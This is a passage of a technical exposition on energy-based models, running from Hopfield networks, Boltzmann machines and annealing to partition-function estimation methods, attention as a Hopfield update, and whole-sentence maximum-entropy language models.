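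The proof also requires the units to update one at a time. If two units with a weight of −1 between them both start at +1 and update together, they will switch to −1, then back to +1, and so on forever. Without symmetric weights, there is in general no energy function. Hopfield simulated this case with 30 units and random asymmetric weights. Most runs still ended in a stable state, but a few ended in a short cycle, and some wandered among a small group of similar states. He argued that the asymmetry adds a term of random sign to each energy change, which acts much like a temperature.

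To store a set of patterns, Hopfield set the weight between units i and j to the sum of x_i·x_j over the patterns x. With a factor of 1/N in front, a network of four units that stores only the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) has weights of ±¼. If the network starts at (+1, +1, −1, +1), the last unit is wrong. It receives −¼ from each of the other three, so its h is −0.75 and it flips to −1. This recovers the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −1.5.

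### The storage limit

When a network stores many patterns, the weights for one interfere with the recall of another. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 units and found that recall broke down at about 0.15 patterns per unit. With 100 units and 5 patterns, nearly every pattern was stable. With 15 patterns, about half changed in fewer than 5 units, and the rest evolved into quite different states.

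A simple estimate explains the interference but not the breakdown. Let α be the number of patterns per unit, and suppose the network is exactly in one stored pattern. Each unit then receives a signal of strength 1 in the right direction, and the other patterns, if random, add Gaussian noise with variance α. At α = 0.138 the noise outweighs the signal in about 0.4% of units, and this fraction rises smoothly with α. The estimate leaves out the feedback that occurs because each unit that flips changes the input to all the others and so adds to the noise.

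Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, included it by treating the network as a spin glass, a magnet whose couplings are random but fixed. Finding the free energy of a typical network requires averaging log Z over all choices of patterns, which is very hard to do directly. They used the replica trick from spin-glass physics, which computes the average of Z^n instead. For a whole number n, this average describes n copies of the network with the same weights. The method then extrapolates to n = 0, because (Z^n − 1)/n tends to log Z there.

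At zero temperature, in the form given by Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, the result is three equations:

m = erf(m/√(2αr)), C = √(2/(παr)) · exp(−m²/(2αr)), r = 1/(1 − C)².

Here m is the overlap with the stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and about 0 for an unrelated state. C measures how strongly the units respond to a small change in their inputs, and r is the factor by which the feedback multiplies the noise variance. The error function erf gives the probability that a Gaussian variable lies within a certain distance of its mean. Writing x for m/√(2αr) turns the three equations into one:

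√(2α) = erf(x)/x − (2/√π)·exp(−x²).

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, rises to a maximum of 0.525 near x = 1.51, and then falls towards zero. So there is no solution, and no recall, if √(2α) exceeds 0.525, or equivalently if α exceeds 0.138. At this limit m = erf(1.51) = 0.967, so fewer than 2% of the units are wrong just before recall fails. Recall therefore fails abruptly, and *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987) reports that the retrieval states "disappear discontinuously".

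Simulations largely agreed with this prediction, which was derived with tools from the theory of magnets. The first careful ones put the limit at 0.145 ± 0.009, according to *Replica Symmetry Breaking in Attractor Neural Network Models*. The replica calculation assumes that all copies are equivalent. In 1986, a refinement that relaxed this assumption gave 0.144, which seemed to explain the small gap between theory and simulation, but that calculation contained an error, and the corrected value is 0.1382. *A generalized Hopfield model to store and retrieve mismatched memory patterns* (2022) lists later simulation estimates between 0.141 and 0.1455 and concludes that the assumption cannot account for the whole difference. The replica trick is also not rigorous. Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model*, proved without it that stable memories exist in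 large networks up to α = 0.113.

The figure of 0.138 applies to random patterns stored with Hopfield's rule when a few wrong units are tolerated. If every unit of every pattern has to be right, the limit is about N/(4 log N), which for 1,000 units is 36 patterns instead of 138. Other storage rules can store N patterns.

The 1985 paper also showed that the stored patterns are the states of lowest energy only below α = 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.138, other states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy. At these loads the memory works because the network gets stuck near a stored pattern, which it would lose if it reached equilibrium at a low temperature.

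### Noise and annealing

Hopfield's rule always moves downhill. To get a Boltzmann distribution, the units must sometimes move uphill, and a small change to the rule is enough. Each unit, when its turn comes, takes the value +1 with probability

1/(1 + exp(−2h_i/T))

and −1 otherwise. As T approaches zero this becomes Hopfield's rule.

Suppose a and b are two configurations that differ only in unit i. The energy difference between them is 2h_i in size, so the rule amounts to choosing between a and b with probabilities proportional to exp(−E_a/T) and exp(−E_b/T). If the network already follows the Boltzmann distribution P, the probability of being in a and moving to b is

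P(a) · exp(−E_b/T) / (exp(−E_a/T) + exp(−E_b/T)).

Since P(a) is exp(−E_a/T)/Z, swapping a and b does not change this expression. As much probability therefore flows from a to b as from b to a, a property called detailed balance, so the Boltzmann distribution stays the same. At any T above zero the network can also get from any configuration to any other, so it approaches the Boltzmann distribution from any starting point.

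So the network and a magnet share a process as well as a formula, but the network's randomness comes from a program's random numbers instead of a heat bath.

In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi used such a process to solve optimisation problems like laying out the components of a computer. The cost function for a layout serves as the energy. Their method, simulated annealing, starts at a high temperature and cools slowly, the way a metalworker cools metal so that its atoms have time to settle into an ordered arrangement.

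For example, suppose a system is in a poor solution of energy 1, and the only path to a better solution of energy 0 passes through a state of energy 3. Under a common version of the rule, the system accepts a move that raises the energy by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T). At T = 2, about 37% of its attempts to leave the poor solution succeed. At T = 0.2, it needs about 22,000 attempts on average, even though the better solution is 148 times as likely as the poor one under the Boltzmann distribution at that temperature. A system that cools too fast therefore stays in the poor solution, just as a liquid that cools too fast to crystallise becomes a disordered glass.

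Hopfield and David Tank applied the idea to electronic circuits. In 1984 Hopfield had shown that units with continuous outputs also have an energy that never increases, if the weights are symmetric and each unit's output rises with its input. Hopfield and Tank encoded problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, in the weights of such a circuit and gradually lowered an effective temperature as it ran. Dehghani points out that this descent guarantees only a local minimum, so it does not solve hard optimisation problems in general.

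### The Boltzmann machine

Hopfield chose the weights by a formula. Between 1983 and 1985 Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and their colleagues, among them David Ackley, turned the question around: given some data, which weights would make a noisy network produce patterns like them? They called the network a Boltzmann machine. Its units are usually 0 or 1, and its energy is

E(s) = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j − Σ b_i s_i,

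with the first sum over pairs of units and the second over single units, each of which has a bias b_i. With 0 and 1 as the states, a unit turns on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−h_i/T)), where h_i now includes the bias. Some units are visible and hold the data. Others are hidden, and they let the machine represent patterns that pairs of visible units cannot.

The smallest example has two visible units, a weight of 1, no biases and T = 1. Three of its four states have energy 0, and the state with both units on has energy −1. The Boltzmann weights exp(−E) are 1, 1, 1 and 2.718, so Z = 5.718. Both units are on with probability 0.475, and each other state has probability 0.175. Updating unit 1 leaves the probability that both are on unchanged. Unit 2 is on with probability 0.475 + 0.175 = 0.650, and when it is on, the update turns unit 1 on with probability 0.731, so both are on afterwards with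 probability 0.650 × 0.731 = 0.475. If the machine starts with both units off and updates them in turn, this probability is 0 after the first update, then 0.366, 0.450, 0.469 and 0.474, so it takes about five updates to get close to equilibrium.

To learn, the machine must raise the probability of the data. For a visible pattern v,

log P(v) = log Σ exp(−E(v, h)/T) − log Z,

where the sum runs over the states h of the hidden units. Differentiating the logarithm of a sum of exponentials gives an average, as with the derivatives of log Z in physics, and −dE/dw_ij is simply s_i·s_j. Averaging over the training examples gives

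d(log P)/dw_ij = (⟨s_i s_j⟩_data − ⟨s_i s_j⟩_model) / T.

For the first average, the visible units are fixed to a training example while the hidden units update. For the second, all units update freely. So the rule strengthens a connection if its two units are on together more often in the data than when the machine runs by itself. The change depends on nothing else about the network.

Suppose both units of the two-unit machine are on in 60% of the data, and the other three states are equally common. At a weight of 1, the model has both units on 47.5% of the time, so the gradient is 0.60 − 0.475 = 0.125. Increasing the weight by that amount, to 1.125, raises the model's average to 0.507. Learning stops when the two averages agree, at a weight of log 4.5, or about 1.50. A Boltzmann machine with no hidden units is the same maximum-entropy model that neuroscientists fit to retinal neurons.

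The Nobel Committee calls T in this model a "fictive temperature". The probabilities depend only on the ratios of the weights and biases to T, so during learning T only sets their scale. Changing T matters only when the weights are held fixed, as in annealing.

Boltzmann machines are slow to train. Each learning step needs two simulations that run to equilibrium, and an exact calculation for 100 units would involve 2^100 states. The Nobel Committee says that the machine was at first of limited practical use. The restricted Boltzmann machine keeps only the connections between visible and hidden units. Given the visible units, the hidden units do not affect one another, so a computer can update them all at once and calculate the data average exactly. The model average still needs simulation or a faster approximation, such as Hinton's contrastive divergence. In the 2000s Hinton, Simon Osindero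 and Yee-Whye Teh trained deep networks one layer at a time as restricted Boltzmann machines, then adjusted all the weights together. This was an important step towards deep learning, although other methods later replaced it.

### Attention as a Hopfield update

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, holds a vector for each token, a word or piece of a word. In its attention layers, each token's vector gives rise to a query q, a key k and a value v, each through its own learned matrix. The output for one token is an average of the values,

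Σ p_i v_i, with p = softmax(q·k_i/√d),

where d is the length of the keys. This looks like a memory that one searches by content, with the query as the fragment.

The connection with Hopfield's network goes through its storage limit. Up to constants, the energy of Hopfield's network is minus the sum of the squared overlaps between the state and the stored patterns. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power n in 2016, and the capacity rose from the order of N to the order of N^(n−1). An exponential function raised it to 2^(N/2), because the pattern with the best match then outweighs a vast number of poor ones. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this to states that are vectors of real numbers. Their energy for a state ξ and stored patterns x_i is, up to a constant,

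E(ξ) = ½|ξ|² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β x_i·ξ).

The second term is the free energy of a softmax over the stored patterns at temperature 1/β. Their update replaces the state with

ξ_new = Σ p_i x_i, with p = softmax(β x_i·ξ).

E cannot rise because the log-sum-exp term is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent plane at ξ. Replacing the term with this plane gives an expression that is never below E and equals E at ξ. This expression is minimized at ξ_new, so E(ξ_new) is at most E(ξ). The update is one step of attention if the stored patterns are the keys, the state is the query, β is 1/√d and the values equal the keys. Multiplying the result by a further matrix allows for values that are linear functions of the keys.

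Suppose a network stores the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives the query (0.8, 0.2). At β = 10, one update gives the patterns weights of 0.998 and 0.002, so the network almost exactly retrieves the first. At β = 1, the weights are 0.646 and 0.354. Repeating the update at β = 1 shrinks the difference between the two components each time, to less than 0.001 after ten updates. This difference, m, follows the rule m_new = tanh(βm/2), which is the textbook equation for the magnetisation of a simple magnet. Like the magnet, the network has a critical temperature, here T = 1/β = 0.5. Below this temperature the network can settle near either pattern, and above it only the average of the two is stable.

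But a transformer layer applies the update only once, and its matrices can also violate the other conditions. How well the correspondence holds depends on the condition considered.

The first difficulty is that ordinary transformers learn the query, key, value and output matrices separately. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a full attention layer is a gradient step on an energy of this kind if the value matrix equals the key matrix and the output matrix equals the query matrix. The researchers, at Microsoft, trained language models of up to a few hundred million parameters with the matrices tied in this way. The tied attention layers had about half the usual parameters, and at this scale the models predicted text only slightly worse than ordinary ones. This does not mean that ordinary transformers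 come close to the energy form on their own.

Xu and colleagues also found that two updates within a layer consistently did better than one, and that with two updates the tied attention layers could beat the standard ones. Three or more gave no consistent gain, possibly because such models are harder to train. Standard transformers also repeat attention, but each layer has different matrices and earlier layers have already changed the stored vectors, so the network does not descend a single energy function. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well separated. In their analysis of trained models, however, the early layers mostly averaged over all the patterns and the later ones averaged over subsets, rather than retrieving a single pattern.

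As long as the other tokens stay fixed, one token's state has an energy whatever the query and key matrices are. A joint energy for all the tokens, like Hopfield's energy for all the units, requires symmetry, meaning that each token acts on the others as they act on it. Models that generate text lack this symmetry because a token can attend only to earlier ones. Training also seems to make their weights less symmetric. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) compared many trained models and found that the combined query–key matrix was more symmetric in encoders such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from both sides, than in text generators such as GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral. Encoders gave better results when their training started from symmetric matrices.

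The correspondence has also suggested new designs. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) shows that attention is the limit of a more general Hopfield network in which the hidden units settle instantly. Dropping that limit gives attention layers that pass their scores to the next layer, and transformers trained with these layers performed better. Claims about the brain have less support. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) calls the link between this kind of attention and memory in the cortex only a "functional analogy".

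An attention layer computes Boltzmann probabilities over the stored patterns and uses them as weights in an average, without sampling. A physicist would call this a mean-field calculation, which replaces fluctuating quantities with their averages.

### Circuits that sample by noise

On an ordinary computer, most of the computation in a Boltzmann machine goes into generating random numbers and making small updates. Some engineers would rather use electrical noise for the sampling. In 2025 Denis Melanson and colleagues at Normal Computing, a start-up, described a circuit board with eight oscillating circuits, each coupled to all the others and driven by a noisy current.

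The energy in such a circuit is real electrical energy and is quadratic in the voltages. It equals ½ Σ A_ij v_i v_j, where the components of the circuit set the matrix A. At equilibrium, the Boltzmann distribution is therefore a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is T times the inverse of A. With A = (2, 1; 1, 2) and T = 1, for example, each voltage has a variance of 2/3 and the two have a covariance of −1/3. The group used the board to draw Gaussian samples, and to invert matrices by measuring how the voltages varied together. The board is closer to the physics than anything else in this section, although its temperature is the strength of the noise that the designers feed in, not the temperature of the room. Its eight variables are far too few for it to compete with an ordinary computer.

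Extropic, another start-up, published a design in 2025 that is closer to a Boltzmann machine. The design's basic part is a transistor circuit that produces random bits, with a control voltage that sets how often the bit is 1. Noise in the transistors thus carries out the update rule for a single unit. The company built and measured these circuits. It also estimated that a full machine would match a graphics processor on a simple image task with about one ten-thousandth of the energy, but this figure comes from an analysis of the design, not a working machine. Although the noise is physical, the energy function is not, because the circuits calculate each unit's input from stored weights, much as a program would.

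## How machine learning computes or avoids the partition function

An energy-based model gives each configuration x an energy E(x) and defines its probability as exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the partition function and T = 1 unless stated otherwise. A circuit that samples using electrical noise never has to sum over configurations to find Z, but a program usually has to either compute Z or use a method that avoids computing it. How hard Z is to compute depends on how many configurations there are.

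When a language model picks the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000, Z has 50,000 terms, which a graphics processor adds up easily. If a model instead gave a single energy to a whole text of 20 tokens, Z would have one term for each of the 50,000^20 possible texts, or about 10^94 terms. A computer adding 10^18 terms a second since the Big Bang would have added about 4 × 10^35 of them. A model that writes one token at a time needs only one short sum per token. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares Z to a debt that such a model pays in instalments, whereas a model of whole texts owes it all at once.

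Leaving Z out does not work, as a small example in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows. Take the energy x²/(2σ²), for which Z = σ√(2π), and fit σ to n measurements. The log-likelihood is

−n log Z(σ) − Σ x²/(2σ²).

The second term alone keeps rising as σ grows, because a very wide bell curve gives every measurement an energy near zero. The Z term falls as σ grows, and the two balance where σ² equals the mean of x². If an approximation to log Z grew with log σ at 0.8 times the true rate, this balance point would shift and the estimated variance would be 25% too high.

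Some calculations don't require Z. Comparing the probabilities of two texts under the same model takes only the difference between their energies. Dai and Du point out that multiplying two models' distributions adds their energies, while mixing two models in chosen proportions requires log Z₁ − log Z₂.

The sum sometimes factorises, as in a linear-chain conditional random field, which labels each word of a sentence and has energy terms only for single labels and neighbouring pairs. With 10 labels and 20 words there are 10^20 labellings, but a left-to-right recursion sums over them all in about 2,000 multiplications. Physicists call this the transfer-matrix method, which Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier introduced for magnets in 1941. The recursion relies on the chain structure and becomes far too slow when every label can interact with every other.

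### Sampling the model's side of the gradient

As with the Boltzmann machine, the gradient of the log-likelihood contains an average over the model's distribution. Random updates like the Boltzmann machine's can sample from this distribution without computing Z, because they depend only on energy differences. This kind of sampling is called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). One version is the Metropolis algorithm, the rule from the annealing example. At T = 1, it accepts a step that raises the energy by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE).

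Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues devised the rule in 1953 to simulate a fluid, and machine learning adopted it unchanged. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which began in particle physics, gives the configuration a momentum and moves it across the energy landscape according to the laws of mechanics. Total energy stays nearly constant, so the program can accept proposals far from the starting point.

Sampling is slow because the chain must reach equilibrium again at every learning step. Hinton's contrastive divergence, from 2002, skips most of this wait by starting the chain at a training example and running only a few steps, often just one. Dai and Du note that the samples therefore stay near the data, so training rarely corrects energies that are too low elsewhere. Suppose four states in a row have energies 0, 5, 5 and −3, and all the data are in the first state. The model gives the first state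 only 5% of its probability and the fourth 95%. But a chain that starts at the data and moves one place at a time accepts a step away only once in about 150 attempts. The samples therefore almost match the data, and learning stalls. Persistent contrastive divergence continues the old chains instead of restarting them, which lets them move further, but they lag behind the changing model.

### Estimating Z along a path

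Sampling can train a model without giving the probabilities it assigns. Computing those requires the partition function Z, which can be estimated by comparing the model with a distribution whose partition function Z₀ is known. If the model has energy E and the known distribution has energy E₀, then Z/Z₀ is the average of exp(−(E(x) − E₀(x))) over samples from the known distribution. The estimate is unreliable when the two distributions barely overlap, because nearly every sample then has a tiny weight and rare samples with large weights dominate the average.

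Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal published in 2001, puts intermediate energies E₁, E₂ and so on between E₀ and the target E_n. Each run draws a starting state x from the known distribution of E₀ and sets a running total W to zero. At stage k, the program holds x fixed, switches the energy from E_(k−1) to E_k, and adds the change, E_k(x) − E_(k−1)(x), to W. It then moves the state by a few MCMC steps that leave the Boltzmann distribution of E_k unchanged. The expected value of exp(−W) is exactly Z_n/Z₀, however few MCMC steps the program takes.

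To see why, give each run the weight exp(−W), and let f(x) be the expected weight in state x. At the start, f(x) = exp(−E₀(x))/Z₀. Switching the energy from E₀ to E₁ multiplies the weight in state x by exp(−(E₁(x) − E₀(x))), so f(x) becomes exp(−E₁(x))/Z₀. The MCMC steps preserve any function proportional to exp(−E₁), so they leave f unchanged. Repeating this at every stage gives f(x) = exp(−E_n(x))/Z₀ at the end, and summing over x gives the expected weight, Z_n/Z₀.

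Christopher Jarzynski had derived this equation for physical systems in 1997. There, a system starts in equilibrium at temperature T, an experimenter changes its energy function, for example by pulling on a molecule, and W is the work this takes. The energy that the molecule exchanges with its surroundings meanwhile is heat, which does not count towards W. Since F = −T log Z,

⟨exp(−W/T)⟩ = exp(−ΔF/T).

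The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so ⟨W⟩ ≥ ΔF, the second law of thermodynamics for this situation. Surprisingly, the work done in fast, wasteful changes still determines the exact free energy difference. Jan Liphardt, Carlos Bustamante and colleagues tested the equation in 2002 by repeatedly unfolding a single RNA molecule, and recovered its free energy change to within about T/2, with T in energy units.

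The three-state system with energies 0, 1 and 2 illustrates both points. Suppose the three states are equally likely at first, so Z₀ = 3, and the energies are switched on in a single jump. The work W is then 0, 1 or 2, with a mean of 1. The average of exp(−W) is 0.501, which gives Z = 3 × 0.501 = 1.503 and ΔF = −ln 0.501 = 0.691. Switching on half the energy, letting the system reach equilibrium and then adding the rest lowers the mean work to 0.84. More stages bring the mean work closer to ΔF.

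The estimate of Z is unreliable when W varies widely between runs. If W has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s at T = 1, the runs that contribute most to the average of exp(−W) lie around s standard deviations below the mean. For s = 5, about one run in 3.5 million falls that low. With too few runs, the estimate of Z is usually too low, which makes the data look more probable under the model than they are. Still, *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) points out that Z does not depend on the observed data, so one good estimate can be reused for every later data set.

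### Bounding Z

Another way to approximate log Z is to use the Gibbs variational principle, by which H(Q) − ⟨E⟩_Q is a lower bound on log Z for any distribution Q. One can search a family of simple distributions for the highest bound. Physicists do this for magnets by treating the spins as independent.

In machine learning the bound matters most for models with hidden causes. Suppose a model generates a picture x by drawing a hidden z from a fixed prior and then drawing x given z. The probability of the picture is the sum of p(x, z) over all z. If we set E(z) = −log p(x, z), this sum is a partition function, and the Boltzmann distribution over z is the probability of each hidden cause given the picture. Neal and Hinton used this in the 1990s to reinterpret an older statistical algorithm, expectation–maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden causes and refitting the model.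 They showed that both steps lower the same free energy, so the algorithm still works if either step is only partly completed.

The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, has a neural network compute Q for each picture. Its training loss is the free energy with a reference distribution, where the prior is the reference:

−⟨log p(x|z)⟩_Q + D(Q‖prior).

Suppose two causes are equally likely beforehand and produce the picture x with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The true −log p(x) is 0.693. A Q that splits evenly between the causes gives a free energy of 0.916, and the excess of 0.223 is the KL divergence from Q to the correct probabilities of the causes given the picture, 0.8 and 0.2. *Energy-Inspired Models* (2019) warns that a Q that is too inflexible can harm the model itself, because training may distort the model to fit Q.

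In an ordinary energy-based model, log Z enters the log-likelihood with a minus sign, so a lower bound on log Z gives an upper bound on the likelihood, and raising that upper bound may not raise the likelihood itself. To address this, two networks are trained against each other: the sampler keeps tightening the bound while the other network adjusts the energy. Dai and Du show that this has the structure of a generative adversarial network with an added entropy term. Without that term, the sampler's objective is optimized by producing only the single lowest-energy output, a familiar failure of generative adversarial networks.

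### Turning Z into a classification problem

Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen's noise-contrastive estimation, from 2010, treats log Z as one more number to learn, c. It mixes real data with an equal amount of artificial noise from a known distribution p_n and trains a classifier to separate them. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that x is real are

−E(x) − c − log p_n(x).

Under maximum likelihood, a free c would decrease without bound, because lowering it raises the probability the model assigns to every data point. Here, a c that is too low makes the classifier misclassify noise as data. In the three-state system with uniform noise, the state of energy 0 has probability 0.665 in the data and 0.333 in the noise, so the correct log-odds are 0.691. The formula gives log-odds of 1.099 − c, and setting this equal to 0.691 gives c = 0.408, which is log 1.503.

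The noise has to resemble the data, because a classifier that can easily tell them apart learns little about the finer structure of the data. In a ranking version, the model must find the one real example among several noise samples. Z cancels in this version, so the method doesn't recover it.

Even the sum over a vocabulary was slow to compute for early neural language models. In 2012 Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh trained models with 80,000-word vocabularies by comparing each real word with 25 noise words, which cut training time by more than a factor of ten. Each context has its own Z, but they fixed every Z at 1 and let the network adapt. The word2vec program of 2013, which learns a vector for each word, simplified the method by dropping the noise probability from the log-odds. With k noise words per real one, its ideal score for a pair of words is the logarithm of the ratio between how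 often they occur together and how often they would by chance, minus log k. These scores are useful for measuring similarity in meaning, but they no longer define a normalised probability. Later hardware made the full sum practical, and today's language models generally compute it.

Physicists had already solved a related problem, although these methods did not come from thermodynamics. In 1976 Charles Bennett worked out how best to estimate the free energy difference between two systems from samples of both. If the energies stay fixed and only the normalizing parameter c is learned, noise-contrastive estimation solves Bennett's equation. Statisticians later derived the same estimator and called it bridge sampling.

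### Differentiating Z away

Z is a constant as far as x is concerned, so the derivative of log p(x) with respect to x is simply −dE/dx. Statisticians call this slope the score. Hyvärinen's score matching, from 2005, fits the model's slope, s = −E′, to the slope of the data's log-density by minimising the average squared difference. The data's slope is unknown, but it appears only in the cross term −⟨s·(log p_data)′⟩ and in a constant. Integration by parts turns the cross term into ⟨s′⟩, which leaves the loss

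⟨½E′(x)² − E″(x)⟩,

an average over the data alone. For the bell curve with energy x²/(2σ²), this is ⟨x²⟩/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ², with its minimum at σ² = ⟨x²⟩. That is the right answer, and Z never came up.

The second derivatives take a lot of computation when the data has many dimensions. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and each needs its own pass through the network. Denoising score matching avoids the second derivatives by adding Gaussian noise to each data point and training the model's slope to point back towards the original. The model then learns the score of slightly blurred data.

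Score matching uses only local slopes, however, so it is nearly insensitive to the proportions of data in distant clusters. If 90% of the data sit in one cluster and 10% in another far away, the slopes inside each cluster are practically the same as for a 50–50 split. Dai and Du explain this weakness by showing that score matching is the limit of contrastive divergence with a single, very small random step from the data. Score matching also requires continuous data, which rules out raw text. For discrete data, Julian Besag's pseudolikelihood, from the 1970s, trains a model to predict each variable from all the others, so each sum covers only one variable's values. It also amounts to a one-step chain and has similar trouble with long-range structure.

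*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2015) introduced diffusion models. The procedure repeatedly adds a little Gaussian noise to an image until only noise remains. If each step is small enough, the reverse step is also approximately Gaussian, so a network only has to learn its mean and variance. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and applies the learned reverse steps. Because every step is a normalised Gaussian, no intractable Z appears.

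The debt to Jarzynski is in the likelihood. A picture's probability is a sum over every path that could lead from noise to it. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rewrote it as an average over noising paths q that start from the picture x,

p(x) = ⟨p(path) / q(path | x)⟩_q,

and said that they took the idea from annealed importance sampling and Jarzynski's equality. Moving the logarithm inside the average, the same step that gives the second law, yields a lower bound on log p(x) to train on. Later work by Yang Song, Stefano Ermon, Jonathan Ho and others showed that this training is essentially denoising score matching at many noise levels, and the strongest noise fills the gaps between clusters where plain score matching fails. Generating a picture takes many passes through the network. The network usually outputs the slopes directly, and these need not be the gradient of any energy.

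### Learning the energy and log Z together

Sander, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Learning of Energy-based Models and their Partition Function*, use an identity that is easy to check by differentiating:

log Z = min over τ of (τ + Z·exp(−τ) − 1).

For any τ, the right-hand side is at least log Z. For Z = 1.503, setting τ = 0 gives 0.503, while the true log Z is 0.408. Because this is an upper bound, unlike the variational one, the energy and τ can both be trained to minimise the same loss. The bound is also linear in Z, so random samples from a reference distribution give an unbiased estimate of it. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-Normalising the Likelihood* also represents the normaliser by a single learned number. When Z depends on an input, as it does for a classifier, Sander and colleagues learn τ with a second network.

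Sander and colleagues tested this on choosing sets of labels, up to 174 at a time (about 10^52 possible sets), and on ranking labels, where computing Z exactly is believed to be intractable. On one collection of photographs, a model with interactions between labels scored 75.2 on a standard accuracy measure, against 71.9 when trained with MCMC and 51.6 when trained adversarially. But the new method also outscored exact maximum likelihood, 75.4 to 70.8, on a simpler model whose Z has an exact formula, so better handling of Z can't explain that gain. They found that using fewer samples can help prevent overfitting.

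The learned τ does not help draw samples from the model, a problem Dai and Du leave open. They add that the exponential in the loss can overflow or fluctuate wildly when energies vary a lot. Whole texts would be a hard case, since a uniformly random string of tokens almost never makes sense.

### Energy-Based Transformers and Energy-Based Fine-Tuning

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, start from the Boltzmann formula but avoid computing Z. Their network takes a text and a candidate prediction, which for language is a probability distribution over the next token, and returns a single energy value. To predict, the program starts from a random candidate and changes it by gradient descent on the energy, taking two steps in the main training runs. Training compares the final candidate with the actual next token, using the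 ordinary log-loss, and adjusts the energy function so that the descent ends closer to that token.

This method uses gradient descent on the energy E, and it neither normalises exp(−E) over the possible candidates nor samples from it. Gradient descent moves towards a single energy minimum, whereas a Boltzmann distribution spreads probability over all the minima. Gladstone and colleagues report a failure that illustrates the difference, in which the model often produced a blurred average when hundreds of training pictures had captions like "giraffe with a long neck".

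At equal size and with equal data, the model did better than a standard transformer on three of four outside text collections, though slightly worse on text like its training data. Taking extra descent steps and choosing the lowest-energy candidate of several improved its predictions by up to 29%. Gladstone and colleagues estimated that training took 6.66 times as much computation per token. According to a newsletter article, *Transformers Energized*, the model needs about ten times a transformer's computation to predict equally well, but its predictions improve 3% faster as computation grows. If the 3% figure is taken literally and both trends continue unchanged, closing the gap would take more than thirty further tenfold increases in computation. The case for these models therefore depends on their use of data and on the extra steps.

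Energy-Based Fine-Tuning, described in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), is even further from a Boltzmann distribution. A language model writes several short continuations of a text, and a frozen copy of the model turns each one into a list of numbers, its features. The training rewards continuations whose features are close to those of the real continuation and penalises them for being too similar to each other. The method has no energy function to evaluate, and the language model normalises its probabilities one token at a time, as usual.

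The name comes from a variation on the method. Add a penalty for moving away from a reference model q, and the best possible distribution over continuations y becomes

q(y) · exp(−χ·φ(y)) / Z,

where φ(y) stands for the features and χ is a vector that depends on the text so far. This is a genuine Boltzmann reweighting, and it follows from Jaynes's kind of argument, with the constraint on the average features softened into a penalty. But Jelassi and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments. The method itself did well. On programming tasks it matched reinforcement learning that uses automatic tests of the code, and it predicted held-out text better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), a companion article, reports similar gains for models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

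### Which methods carried physics across

Annealed importance sampling has the closest link to statistical mechanics, because the same proof covers a molecule being stretched in a laboratory and a computer program. The proof assumes that runs start in equilibrium and that the moves preserve the current Boltzmann distribution. These assumptions could be false for a real molecule and its surroundings, but a programmer can satisfy them by choosing a starting distribution that is easy to sample exactly and designing the moves to preserve each distribution. Diffusion models took their averaging over paths from physics, but the programmer sets the noise, which in a physical system comes from a heat bath.

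Machine learning took MCMC from physics, where it was used to simulate systems at equilibrium. Contrastive divergence runs the chain for only a few steps, usually stopping before it reaches equilibrium. Variational methods use Gibbs's inequality, which is a theorem of probability as well as physics and holds without any thermal system. Noise-contrastive estimation and score matching have statistical proofs. A physicist would call the score a force, but Hyvärinen's derivation of score matching does not depend on the physical concept of energy.

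## Language models as Boltzmann distributions over whole texts

A language model normalises its probabilities at each token, and their product gives a distribution over whole texts. This distribution can also be written as exp(−energy)/Z, with one energy for each complete text. Researchers built models of this kind in the 1990s. The idea has become important again because the exact optimum of the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback is a Boltzmann distribution over whole texts.

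### Whole-sentence models of the 1990s

Most language models of the early 1990s were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and ignore everything earlier. Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, looked further back with trigger pairs, in which one word makes another more likely later in the same document, as "court" might for "verdict". In the same year Adam Berger, Stephen Della Pietra and Vincent Della Pietra of IBM explained how to use maximum entropy for language in general, with examples such as choosing the French word for "in". By Jaynes's calculation, the next word w after a history h has the probability

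P(w | h) = exp(Σ λ_i f_i(h, w)) / Z(h),

where each f_i is a feature, such as the presence of a trigger pair, and λ_i is its weight.

Every history needs its own Z(h), which made these models very slow on the computers of the time. Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, also objected that a word-by-word model is a poor fit for properties of the whole sentence, such as whether it contains a verb. Their model gives each sentence s a single score:

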